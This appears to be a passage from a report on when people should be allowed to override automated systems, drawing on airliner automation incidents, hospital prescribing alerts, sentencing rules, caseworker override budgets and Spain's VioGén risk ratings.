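The commission blamed the design of the flight computers as well as the crew and their training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines*. Airlines had already reported three similar incidents by 1991, and in 1993 Airbus recommended a change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode. China Airlines had planned the change for this aircraft but had not yet made it. With the change, the first officer's push would have overridden the autopilot by disconnecting it, rather than only opposing it.

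### The 2025 JetBlue incident

Some faults end before pilots can override the automation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot corrected the problem after four or five seconds, according to the French accident investigator BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

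JetBlue identified the cause as one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn control commands into movements of the wings and tail. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data in such computers. In late November 2025, European regulators issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers, temporarily grounding A320s around the world. The directive, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, also bars airlines from putting an affected computer back into a modified aircraft.

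The exact cause is still in dispute. The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the BEA notice doesn't mention solar radiation and says the pitch-down probably happened as one ELAC took over from another. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data in one computer might have made the other take over.

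Whatever the cause, a stronger case-level override would have made little difference, because the autopilot had corrected the fault within seconds. The directive was a system-level override that removed the suspect computers even from aircraft whose pilots had never noticed a problem. The grounding of the 737 MAX likewise did not depend on each crew recognising MCAS.

### What makes an override usable

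An override works only if four conditions hold:

1. **The pilot can tell what is acting.** The Lion Air crew looked for an instrument fault, and the China Airlines crew didn't notice that the stabilizer was moving.
2. **The pilot knows how to stop it.** The Lufthansa crew had to turn off a data unit to get rid of a limit on the stick. The best control is one that pilots would use anyway, such as pulling back on the column.
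3. **The pilot has enough time and strength.** The Ethiopian crew had to pull with a force of more than 90 pounds for minutes at low altitude.
4. **The aircraft is controllable afterwards.** The cutout switches stopped MCAS on the Ethiopian flight but left the stabilizer where it was.

The four conditions are hard to meet together. If each holds 90 percent of the time when the ones before it hold, all four hold only about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

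The measure r(h − m) leaves this out because it assumes that every override takes effect. Let r now be the share of cases in which people try to override, and p the share of those attempts that succeed. If a failed attempt simply leaves the system's action in place, and success is equally likely whether or not the human is right, the change in accuracy is

r × p × (h − m)

The Ethiopian crew were right to override MCAS, but their attempt failed and gained them nothing. A failed override can even be worse than no override at all, as it was at Nagoya.

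A manufacturer can estimate how often pilots will recover from an automation fault by putting ordinary crews in a simulator, introducing a fault without warning and counting how many regain control. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA and Boeing ran simulator evaluations with airline crews chosen to represent the pilots who would fly it. But such tests can't easily show that an override is reliable enough. If 30 crews out of 30 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, which is far too high if each failure could destroy an airliner. It is safer to limit what the automation can do, so that a crew that reacts slowly or misunderstands the fault can still fly the aircraft.

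## Requiring a reason or a second approval: prescribing alerts

A doctor writing a prescription usually has time to explain an override, unlike a pilot whose aircraft is diving. A hospital can therefore ask for a reason, or for a colleague's agreement, before the override takes effect. This makes careless overrides harder but still lets doctors act on what they know about the patient. However, the extra step may discourage overrides that would have helped.

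Suppose doctors override 100 yes-or-no warnings and are right in 60 cases. If the extra step discourages half of all overrides, good and bad alike, it prevents 20 mistakes but loses 30 correct decisions. If it stops 25 of the bad overrides and only five of the good ones, doctors make 20 more correct decisions. In general, a step that deters the same share d of good and bad overrides changes accuracy by

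−d × r(h − m)

This is d times the effect of banning all overrides. So a hurdle that just slows everyone down helps only where a ban would help more.

### From a notice to a block

When a doctor enters an order, prescribing software checks it against a list of rules, taking into account the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and laboratory results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examines a Boston hospital group that had about 5,000 rules for drug interactions alone, even after a committee had worked to reduce false alarms.

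Alerts differ in how much they require of the prescriber. A passive notice appears without interrupting the work. A soft stop interrupts, but the prescriber can go ahead after acknowledging it or giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order, either absolutely or until a third party approves it.

| Alert | What the prescriber must do to go ahead | Override rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | Free override |
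| Soft stop, click only | Acknowledge the warning | Free override |
| Soft stop with a reason | Choose or type a reason | Justified override |
| Hard stop with an exception | Get approval, usually from a pharmacist | Justified override |
| Hard stop without an exception | Change the order | No override |

The Boston hospitals used several of these approaches, depending on how dangerous the drug interaction was. If two drugs were life-threatening together, the doctor had to discontinue one of them. If the combination was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor had to cancel the order or pick a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended". For less serious interactions, the software only displayed a notice.

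Researchers don't use these labels consistently. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their alert a hard stop, although doctors could get past it by choosing a reason or asking for a reminder at the next visit. Anyone comparing studies should look at what the prescriber had to do rather than what the alert was called.

### How often doctors override, and how often reviewers agree

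Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Pharmacists or physicians then went through samples of the patients' records and judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. Part of this enormous spread comes from the type of alert. Two of the studies, both by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types at once, one for outpatients and one for patients in hospital:

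| Alert | Outpatient alerts overridden | Of these, appropriate | Inpatient alerts overridden | Of these, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51.9% | 98% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 68.2% | 62% |

In the outpatient study, doctors also overrode 78 percent of warnings about patients with weak kidneys, almost the same share as for allergy warnings. The reviewers agreed with 92 percent of the allergy overrides but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

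The two types of alert need different remedies. If doctors are right nine times out of ten when they dismiss allergy warnings, the hospital should fix the warnings, perhaps by removing old or mistaken allergies from patients' records. Requiring a reason would mostly make doctors explain decisions that were already correct. A stop would be more useful for kidney warnings, because many of those overrides are bad.

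The share of overrides judged appropriate is a looser measure than override accuracy, though, because it records reviewers' opinions of the decisions rather than what happened to the patients. Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm. Reviewers' judgments also depend heavily on their criteria. Slight and colleagues judged 68 percent of interaction-warning overrides appropriate, while Nanji and colleagues judged 12 percent appropriate in their outpatient study. The two studies appear to have used the same alerts, since both covered 2009 to 2011, both reported that doctors overrode 60.2 percent of interaction warnings, and their research teams overlapped.

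One reason for the gap may be that Slight and colleagues first asked only whether the combination of drugs was acceptable in principle. When they also checked whether the doctor had done what was needed to make it safe, 214 of the 496 overrides (43 percent) passed both tests. Findings on kidney warnings differ too. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 29 percent of a sample of overrides were appropriate, while Nanji and colleagues found 12 percent. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another, but they were applying the same criteria. A hospital needs to use the same criteria as a published study to compare its own figure with that study's.

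### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may start dismissing them all without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Suppose that only five of every 100 warnings matter. A doctor who dismisses all of them is right 95 times, which looks like excellent judgement, but misses every real danger. If a needless change of drug does one unit of harm and a missed danger does 30, dismissing every warning does 150 units of harm and obeying every warning does 95. Reading the warnings and acting only on the five that matter would be better than either, but a busy doctor may not have the time or attention to do so.

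A high override rate can mean that doctors have stopped reading alerts or that they are correctly dismissing bad ones, though people often treat it as proof of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one stated how to measure fatigue, which it did by counting alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often doctors respond appropriately when an alert is new, then looking for a lasting decline after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet tested this measure, but it would at least distinguish fatigue from justified overrides.

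Ray and colleagues also argue that tired doctors would dismiss all types of warning at similar rates. But doctors in the outpatient study overrode 24 percent of one type and 85 percent of another, so they were evidently telling warnings apart, even if they often misjudged the ones about interactions and kidneys. If misjudgement is the problem, showing fewer alerts may not help much, and explaining the danger more clearly may help more.

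### The warfarin trial

This report's opening example of an antibiotic and a blood thinner has a real counterpart. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together, so Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that blocked the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the results.

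Clinicians saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or, without anyone's approval, by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times, so few of them seem to have treated it as a loophole.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the alert or the usual phone calls. They counted a success when the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes of the alert, or of when it would have appeared. The success rate was 57 percent (111 of 194 cases) with the alert and 13.5 percent (20 of 148) in the control group.

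Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88 percent less likely to reorder the drug, but 88 percent is the drop in the odds. The share who reordered fell by about half, from 86.5 to 43 percent. The ten-minute limit may also have made the alert look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's phone call could easily come later. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although a difference remained at the end.

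The alert also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get a needed preventive dose. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays, but the hospital's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early, in February 2007. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

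It is hard to tell whether the alert did more good than harm. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 blocked orders. They gave up 111, so the alert prevented about 85 repeat orders, or about 21 for each of the four delays. But several alerts often concerned the same patient. Only 52 patients were involved, and about one in 13 of them had a delay. Nobody checked how many patients would have bled without the alert, which we would need to know to weigh its benefit against the delays.

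The exception for urgent need did not prevent these delays, even though a clinician could use it by making a phone call. A blocked order can be lost if the clinician plans to deal with it later but forgets or goes off shift. A hospital that uses hard stops should keep every blocked order on someone's list until that person approves it or confirms that the patient doesn't need the drug.

### Hard stops against soft stops

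*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a second trial by the same researchers, tested a warning about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise the risk of bleeding. One group of clinicians had to respond to the warning before continuing, while the other got the software's ordinary passive notice. Clinicians gave up the order after 25 percent of the alerts that required a response and 28 percent of the passive ones. Requiring a response had no benefit here, whereas blocking the order in the other trial had a large effect. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

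Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in 2018. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, only four of the studies compared hard and soft stops directly. Hard stops worked better in three of them. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds of alert worked better than none, but neither was clearly better than the other. No study compared how often the two harmed patients, so the results show that hard stops change what doctors do, but not whether patients are better off.

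A stop can also lead staff to work around it. In one of the studies, clinicians avoided a note template that required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. False data is worse than an open override because the next doctor may rely on it, and the hospital's records will show that everybody complied.

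Newer studies of alerts also rarely measure what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. These were 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment but only eight of the 13 randomised trials, so weak designs probably make alerts look better than they are. Only about ten studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. The rest could have missed problems like those in the warfarin trial. If its researchers had recorded only prescriptions, they would have reported a success and never known about the four delays.

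### What doctors write when they must give a reason

Requiring a reason is meant to make doctors think again before overriding the alert, but they might just type a few words to get past the screen.

Slight and colleagues checked doctors' recorded reasons for overriding drug interaction warnings against the patients' charts. They sampled eight overrides from each of 62 doctors who overrode these warnings unusually often. The most common reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient. In 121 of those cases, the drug combination was acceptable only if the patient was monitored, but the charts showed monitoring in just 43 (36 percent). Doctors who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Many of these overrides were sensible at the time but became unsafe because nobody followed up.

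Missing reasons were misleading too. In 80 cases the doctor chose "Other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The most common was that the patient had taken both drugs before. An auditor who read only the reason field would therefore have trusted many doctors who did not keep their promises, and suspected many who may have had a good reason but didn't type it. The doctors studied were those who overrode alerts most often, and doctors who override less may well write better reasons.

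Samal and colleagues studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it in 60 percent of cases, mostly saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In another 15 percent they chose "remind me next visit", the only way to bypass the alert without giving a reason, and some did so repeatedly. One doctor typed only "x", and another asked for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

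Yet in the trial as a whole, doctors who saw the alert took a recommended action for 50 percent of patients, compared with 35 percent among doctors who did not see it. Blood pressure also fell more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Doctors often dismissed the alert and then did what it recommended outside it, so anyone who judged it by its override rate might have switched it off.

Some of the typed reasons were also useful to the people who maintain the software. "Angioedema to ACE!" means the recommended type of drug had once made the patient's face or throat swell, which is the kind of private information that justifies an override. "Not PCP" means the alert reached a doctor who wasn't the patient's primary care physician. If many doctors type the same thing, the hospital can correct the rule once for everybody. The reasons can be useful in this way even if writing them never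 changes a doctor's mind, but only if somebody reads them.

### When the reason goes into the patient's record

Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran the best test of whether a required reason can change decisions. They chose an error that is easy to recognise. Colds, acute bronchitis and flu don't respond to antibiotics, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. The trial randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive one or more of three interventions for 18 months, or none:

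- **Suggested alternatives.** The software listed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification.** The software asked the clinician to justify the antibiotic in free text. The explanation went into the patient's record, and if the clinician left it blank, the record said that there was no justification.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email told clinicians how their rate of unnecessary prescribing compared with that of the best performers.

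Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent of visits in the justification group. It also fell from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control group, perhaps because those clinicians had been taught the guidelines and knew they were being observed. The justification requirement therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of the 18-point fall in its group. Prescribing fell about five points more with peer comparison than in the control group, and suggested alternatives had no clear effect. An earlier, smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found a similar overall fall, from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but no significant effect of any one intervention on prescribing for these illnesses.

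The researchers then ended the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent, while the control group's rate kept falling, from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. The gap between them shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two and was no longer statistically significant. The peer comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 percent and stayed significantly lower than the control group's.

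Requiring written justifications seems more likely to have worked by making bad prescriptions awkward while the rule was in force than by teaching clinicians when antibiotics are useless, because a lesson should have lasted longer. Few doctors want to write in a patient's record that they gave an antibiotic for a cold because the patient asked for it. The researchers suggest that the effect of peer comparison lasted because it didn't depend on a prompt whose absence clinicians would notice, and because careful prescribing may have become part of how clinicians saw themselves.

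A rule that works only while it is in force can still be useful to a hospital, which can leave it in place. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to other decisions, because requiring a reason should work best where a bad reason is easy to recognise from what is written. An antibiotic for a cold is nearly always a mistake, so a doctor who tries to justify one will usually find nothing to write. But a doctor who wants to combine two risky drugs can honestly write "will monitor", and a reader can't tell from that whether anyone went on to do the monitoring.

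### A judge's reasons

Sentencing has a much more demanding version of the same rule. In American federal courts, guidelines set a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The range has been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, but a judge who goes outside it must state the specific reason in open court and in writing.

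The prosecutor or the defendant can appeal the sentence, and a higher court can overturn it if the judge's explanation is inadequate. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a large departure from the guidelines needs a stronger justification than a small one, though appeal courts must not demand extraordinary circumstances. The judge's written reasons also go to the US Sentencing Commission, which can revise the guidelines if judges keep departing from them for the same reason.

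How strictly the reasons are reviewed seems to matter. In 2003 Congress told appeal courts to review departures from the sentencing guidelines afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, and required more specific written reasons. Judges then departed less often. This is weak evidence, because Congress and the Justice Department were also pressing judges in other ways, and fewer departures do not necessarily mean better sentences. A judge who loses an appeal over a poor explanation can also often impose the same sentence again with a better explanation.

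A judge must explain any sentence, but a brief explanation is often enough for one within the guideline range. This makes it easier to follow the guidelines, even in a case that deserves an exception. Prescribing alerts create the same bias, because doctors must explain why they override a warning but not why they follow one that is wrong.

### A pilot's reasons

Under American aviation law, by contrast, a pilot in command facing an emergency that requires immediate action may break any of the general flight rules to the extent needed to deal with it. The pilot must send a written report afterward if the FAA asks for one. A pilot with smoke in the cabin, for example, can turn back at once without a clearance and need only tell the controller as soon as possible.

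The pilot needs no approval before acting, so the rule can't cause the kind of delay that ended the warfarin trial. It still discourages abuse, because the FAA can suspend or revoke the licence of a pilot whose emergency turns out to be an excuse. But a later report cannot undo a bad override. The rule rests on the view that making every pilot wait would be worse than letting some act wrongly and dealing with the consequences afterwards.

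### Choosing when, to whom and with what result

These rules all require people to account for an override, but they differ in almost everything else:

| Rule | When the reason is due | Who reads it | What happens to a bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston interaction alerts | Before the order | No set reader | The order goes ahead |
| Antibiotic justification | Before the order | Anyone who opens the patient's record | The order goes ahead, but the reason stays on file |
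| Warfarin hard stop | Before the order | A pharmacist, in most cases | The order stays blocked |
| Federal sentencing | With the sentence | Both parties and any appeal court | The court can overturn the sentence |
| Pilot's emergency power | Afterwards, on request | The FAA | The pilot can lose the licence |

Whether to ask for the reason before or after the drug is given depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. A concentrated dose of potassium injected too fast can stop the heart within minutes, so a second person should approve the order first. The bleeding risk from warfarin and the antibiotic usually builds up over several days, so a hospital could release the first dose immediately and have a pharmacist review the order within a day. With that design, the patients who waited for their drugs would probably have avoided the delay, and the pharmacist could still have stopped most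 of the dangerous combinations in time. No trial has compared the two designs for this pair of drugs, so a hospital that tries later review should count both bleeds and delays.

The choice of reader matters at least as much. A pharmacist can add knowledge that the doctor lacks, but only with enough time to look at the case. If the pharmacist approves every request, the alert works like a soft stop but takes longer. If nobody has time to read the reasons as they come in, a hospital can sample them, as Slight and colleagues did, and check whether doctors did what they promised. It could also require a doctor who selects "will monitor" to order the blood test on the same screen, which would directly address the 78 cases out of 121 in which the monitoring never happened.

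Giving a bad reason for an override should have some consequence, or people will learn to type "x" instead of a reason. But heavy penalties discourage good overrides, as they probably do for judges who fear being blamed for releasing someone against a recommendation. An antibiotic justification note is a mild penalty, and in the trial it was enough. Where the penalty is heavier, doctors should also have to answer for obeying a wrong warning. Otherwise, obeying is always safer for the doctor, even when it harms the patient.

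## Limiting overrides by number, direction or person

Partial override rules out some overrides in advance, as the locked controls in fighter jets do, whereas a doctor who must give a reason can still override any alert. An organisation might cap the number of overrides each person gets, allow overrides only in the safer direction, or reserve them for people who have used them well.

### A budget of overrides

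If a caseworker has a set number of overrides for the year, using one today leaves one fewer for a more serious case later. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out when to use one. In their model, a caseworker handles T cases one after another and may override K times. In each case, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, but sometimes the other would benefit more, and the difference is the gain from overriding. With k overrides in hand and t cases still to come after this one, the caseworker should override only if the gain is at least

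V(t, k) − V(t, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit to expect from the remaining cases. The difference is what the caseworker gives up by having one override fewer.

Suppose a caseworker has two cases and can use only one override. Half of all cases offer no gain from an override, and the rest offer a gain of 10 on average. If the caseworker saves the override for the second case, they will use it there for any gain at all, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. They should therefore use it on the first case only if the gain exceeds 5. A gain of 7 justifies using the override, but a gain of 3 does not, even though a saved override will go unused half the time.

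How often the caseworker should wait depends on how the gains are spread. If every case with a gain offers exactly 10, the caseworker should override at the first chance, since no later case can be better. If instead nine in ten of those cases offer a gain of 1 and the rest offer 91, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but the caseworker should pass over the small gains, and so will override in the first case only 5 percent of the time. This rule gives an expected total gain of 9.3, compared with 7.5 from overriding at the first gain of any size.

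Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains doesn't by itself affect how often the caseworker overrides. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be too. In their simulation of 20 cases and five overrides, the caseworker saved overrides for the last few cases when large gains were rare, but overrode at a nearly steady rate when gains were similar in size. So a burst of overrides in December doesn't necessarily mean that staff are just using up their allowance.

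In this model an override never makes things worse, so a budget can't beat free override. The best argument for a budget is that real overrides include bad ones. In the broken-leg example, the person made ten excellent overrides and fifty on hunches, for a net loss of twenty correct decisions. If the same person had a budget of ten and saved it for the broken legs, they would gain ten. But if they couldn't tell a broken leg from a hunch and used the budget at random, they would lose about three on average. A budget limits the damage from poor judgement, but it produces a net gain only if people know which of their overrides are best.

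A budget also fails when there are more exceptional cases than it allows. A hospital should not leave a patient on a dangerous drug because the doctor has no overrides left. A safer design would let doctors exceed the cap with a colleague's approval, so the rule becomes justified override once the budget runs out.

### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. These caseworkers had no algorithm and no override budget, so the researchers trained a short decision tree on the placements to reconstruct the usual practice and counted each departure from it as an override. Some of these departures may be counted as overrides only because the tree reconstructed the usual practice incorrectly.

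The caseworkers' choices varied with the places available. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that they sent a household to a shelter instead were 19 percent lower for every 4.4 extra departures from transitional housing in the previous week (one standard deviation). The odds of any override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. Override rates were higher in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most other months.

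The model predicts early use when gains are similar in size. But Pokharel and colleagues point out that households who waited over the weekend may have arrived on Monday in worse shape, which would raise the override rate even without budgeting. The records show when caseworkers departed from routine but not how much any household gained from its placement, so they can't be used to test whether a budget would have helped.

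### Raising a rating but never lowering it

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form, and the VioGén algorithm uses the answers to rate her risk of another attack as low, medium, high or extreme. The rating determines her protection, which ranges from follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

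The current rules, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. They let officers raise the automatic rating if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover and think the woman needs better protection. Officers can't lower the rating themselves, and it can come down only through a new assessment. After the first follow-up, if nothing further happens, police must reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within seven days and medium-risk cases within 30 days.

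Officers can still lower a rating indirectly, because they fill in the form. They can redo it as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, until the report goes to the court, and only the last version counts. This gives them time to replace "don't know" answers with facts, but an officer who thought a rating too high could also change a doubtful "yes" to "no". An audit of a one-way rule should therefore examine the recorded overrides and compare successive versions of the form.

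The often-quoted figure that officers accept VioGén's rating 95 percent of the time dates from 2014. The Interior Ministry's book *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* cites it when describing a more permissive rule, which let officers who disagreed assign any level they thought right and give their reasons. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the changes were upward, or how often officers use the present one-way right. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) repeated the figure, and noted that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped to develop it.

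At least one case in which officers lowered a rating went to court. In September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the ministry over a woman whose husband had killed her. According to *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (2023), VioGén had rated her risk as low, but officers recorded that they detected no risk and did not inquire further. One case can't show that officers were usually wrong to lower ratings, but it helps explain why a ministry would forbid it. The 2025 rules also abolished the "no risk detected" level, noting that serious attacks sometimes followed that rating.

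The upward changes would be hard to score even with full records. When an officer raises a woman's rating, she gets more protection, so if no attack follows, the officer may have been wrong about the danger or the protection may have worked.

### Trading missed dangers for false alarms

Suppose a system rates 1,000 women, 50 of whom will be attacked again unless the police protect them. It gives 150 women a high rating, including 30 of the 50. Officers then raise the ratings of 85 other women, including ten of the 50. If the rules also let officers lower ratings, they lower 60 of the high ones, five of them wrongly.

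| Rule | Women in danger with a low rating | Women protected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 20 | 120 |
| Officers may only raise ratings | 10 | 195 |
| Officers may raise or lower ratings | 15 | 140 |

The one-way rule finds five more women in danger than letting officers change ratings both ways, but it also protects 55 more who didn't need it. It is the better rule if missing one woman in danger is more than 11 times as bad as protecting one needlessly, and most people would probably say it is that much worse.

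That comparison assumes the police can protect everyone with a high rating. The one-way rule gives 235 women a high rating, while the two-way rule gives 175. Suppose the police have enough patrols for 175, and full protection prevents half of all attacks. Under the two-way rule, 35 women in danger get full protection, which prevents 17 or 18 attacks. Under the one-way rule, 40 women in danger each get about three quarters of full protection. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, that prevents about 15 attacks. A one-way right can therefore leave women less safe unless the budget for protection grows with the number of high ratings. Under the Spanish rules, each level's protective measures are compulsory, and officers who lack the means to carry them out must notify whoever can assign more.

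The trade-off is much worse for killings, which are rare. Martínez, García and colleagues estimate that about 16 of the women killed by partners or former partners in Spain each year were already in VioGén. A separate scale within the system, which flags potentially lethal cases, would identify at most about 13 of them. In an average month of 2024, about 11,000 cases carried that flag, or more than 800 for each of those 13 killings.

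Critics think VioGén's ratings are too low. At the end of August 2026, 89,016 of the 106,549 active cases (about 84 percent) were low-risk and only 1,178 were high or extreme, according to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026). *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review in October because only 1 percent of active cases were in the top two levels. That small share doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since most women in the system will not face a lethal attack. But having so many cases at the lowest level makes the ban on lowering ratings less harmful, because officers could lower only the other 16 percent.

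The ministry is also preparing new risk factors after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). If officers keep raising ratings for the same reason, adding that reason to the form is better than relying on each officer to notice it.

### Reserving the right for people who use it well

About 10 percent of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study beat the algorithm when they overrode it. A court would gain a great deal by letting only those judges override, if it could identify them. To do so, it would need to know what the system recommended in each case, what the judge chose and what happened afterwards. The judges would also need to see similar mixes of cases, or those with harder cases would look less skilled.

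Luck can make a doctor's override record misleading. Suppose 100 doctors each override 20 yes-or-no recommendations, and each doctor has only a 50 percent chance of being right each time. About six will still be right at least 14 times, and a hospital that reserved overrides for doctors with 70 percent accuracy would select those six. The hospital would need about 200 scored overrides per doctor to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing, by the usual statistical standard, a doctor who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is right half the time. A doctor who overrides once a week would take nearly four years to reach that number.

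The hospital can reduce this error by pulling each doctor's score towards the group's average. If doctors' true accuracy typically differs by only about five percentage points from an average of 50 percent, the best estimate for a doctor who scored 70 percent on 20 overrides is about 53 percent. Published figures on cancer diagnosis in English family practices have a similar problem. *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators* concludes that chance would dominate any ranking based on the unreliable measures of patient outcomes, but that measures of what practices do can be reliable enough to rank them.

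Seniority may be a poor substitute, although it is convenient because a hospital already knows it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that among 140 radiologists, years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from an AI system's help. Predicting who benefits isn't quite the same as predicting who overrides well, and junior residents did reject good advice especially often in the ear study. A hospital that wants to let only specialists override should at least check its own records first to see whether they do it better.

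A scoring system can also be unfair to staff. In the outpatient study of prescribing alerts, reviewers agreed with most overrides of allergy warnings but few overrides of kidney warnings, so a doctor who mostly sees allergy warnings will score well. Scores should therefore compare doctors on the same type of warning. Doctors who lose the right to override also can't earn it back by overriding well. The hospital could let them record what they would have done while the system's decision stands, then score those disagreements wherever the right answer later becomes clear. A colleague who can override should be within reach in case one of these doctors spots a real danger.

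Giving everyone the same rule isn't a safe way around these difficulties. The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied radiologists at American veterans' hospitals who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If they had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, but they also differed in skill. A radiologist who can't easily tell the sick from the healthy, and who considers a missed case nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, does well to diagnose more people.

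In simulations, making every radiologist use the same threshold for a diagnosis reduced false alarms but increased missed cases, and did more harm than good overall. Adjusting the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only slightly. Improving the weaker radiologists' skill helped much more. Combining two radiologists' readings closed 35 percent of the gap to perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors were independent.

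The study applies only by analogy, because it involved no algorithm and no overrides. But a single override quota is also a uniform rule, and it could prevent less skilled doctors from taking extra precautions that make sense given their skill. The simulations also suggest that a hospital may gain more from training or second opinions than from allowing only some doctors to override.

### Small permitted adjustments

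An organisation can also limit the size of each change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in experiments that used simple statistical models and predate today's AI systems. Participants forecast students' test scores for money, and chose between relying on their own forecasts and on a model they knew to be imperfect. About half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70 percent when they could adjust each forecast a little. It hardly mattered whether the limit was two, five or ten points, so participants seemed to want some control but not a lot.

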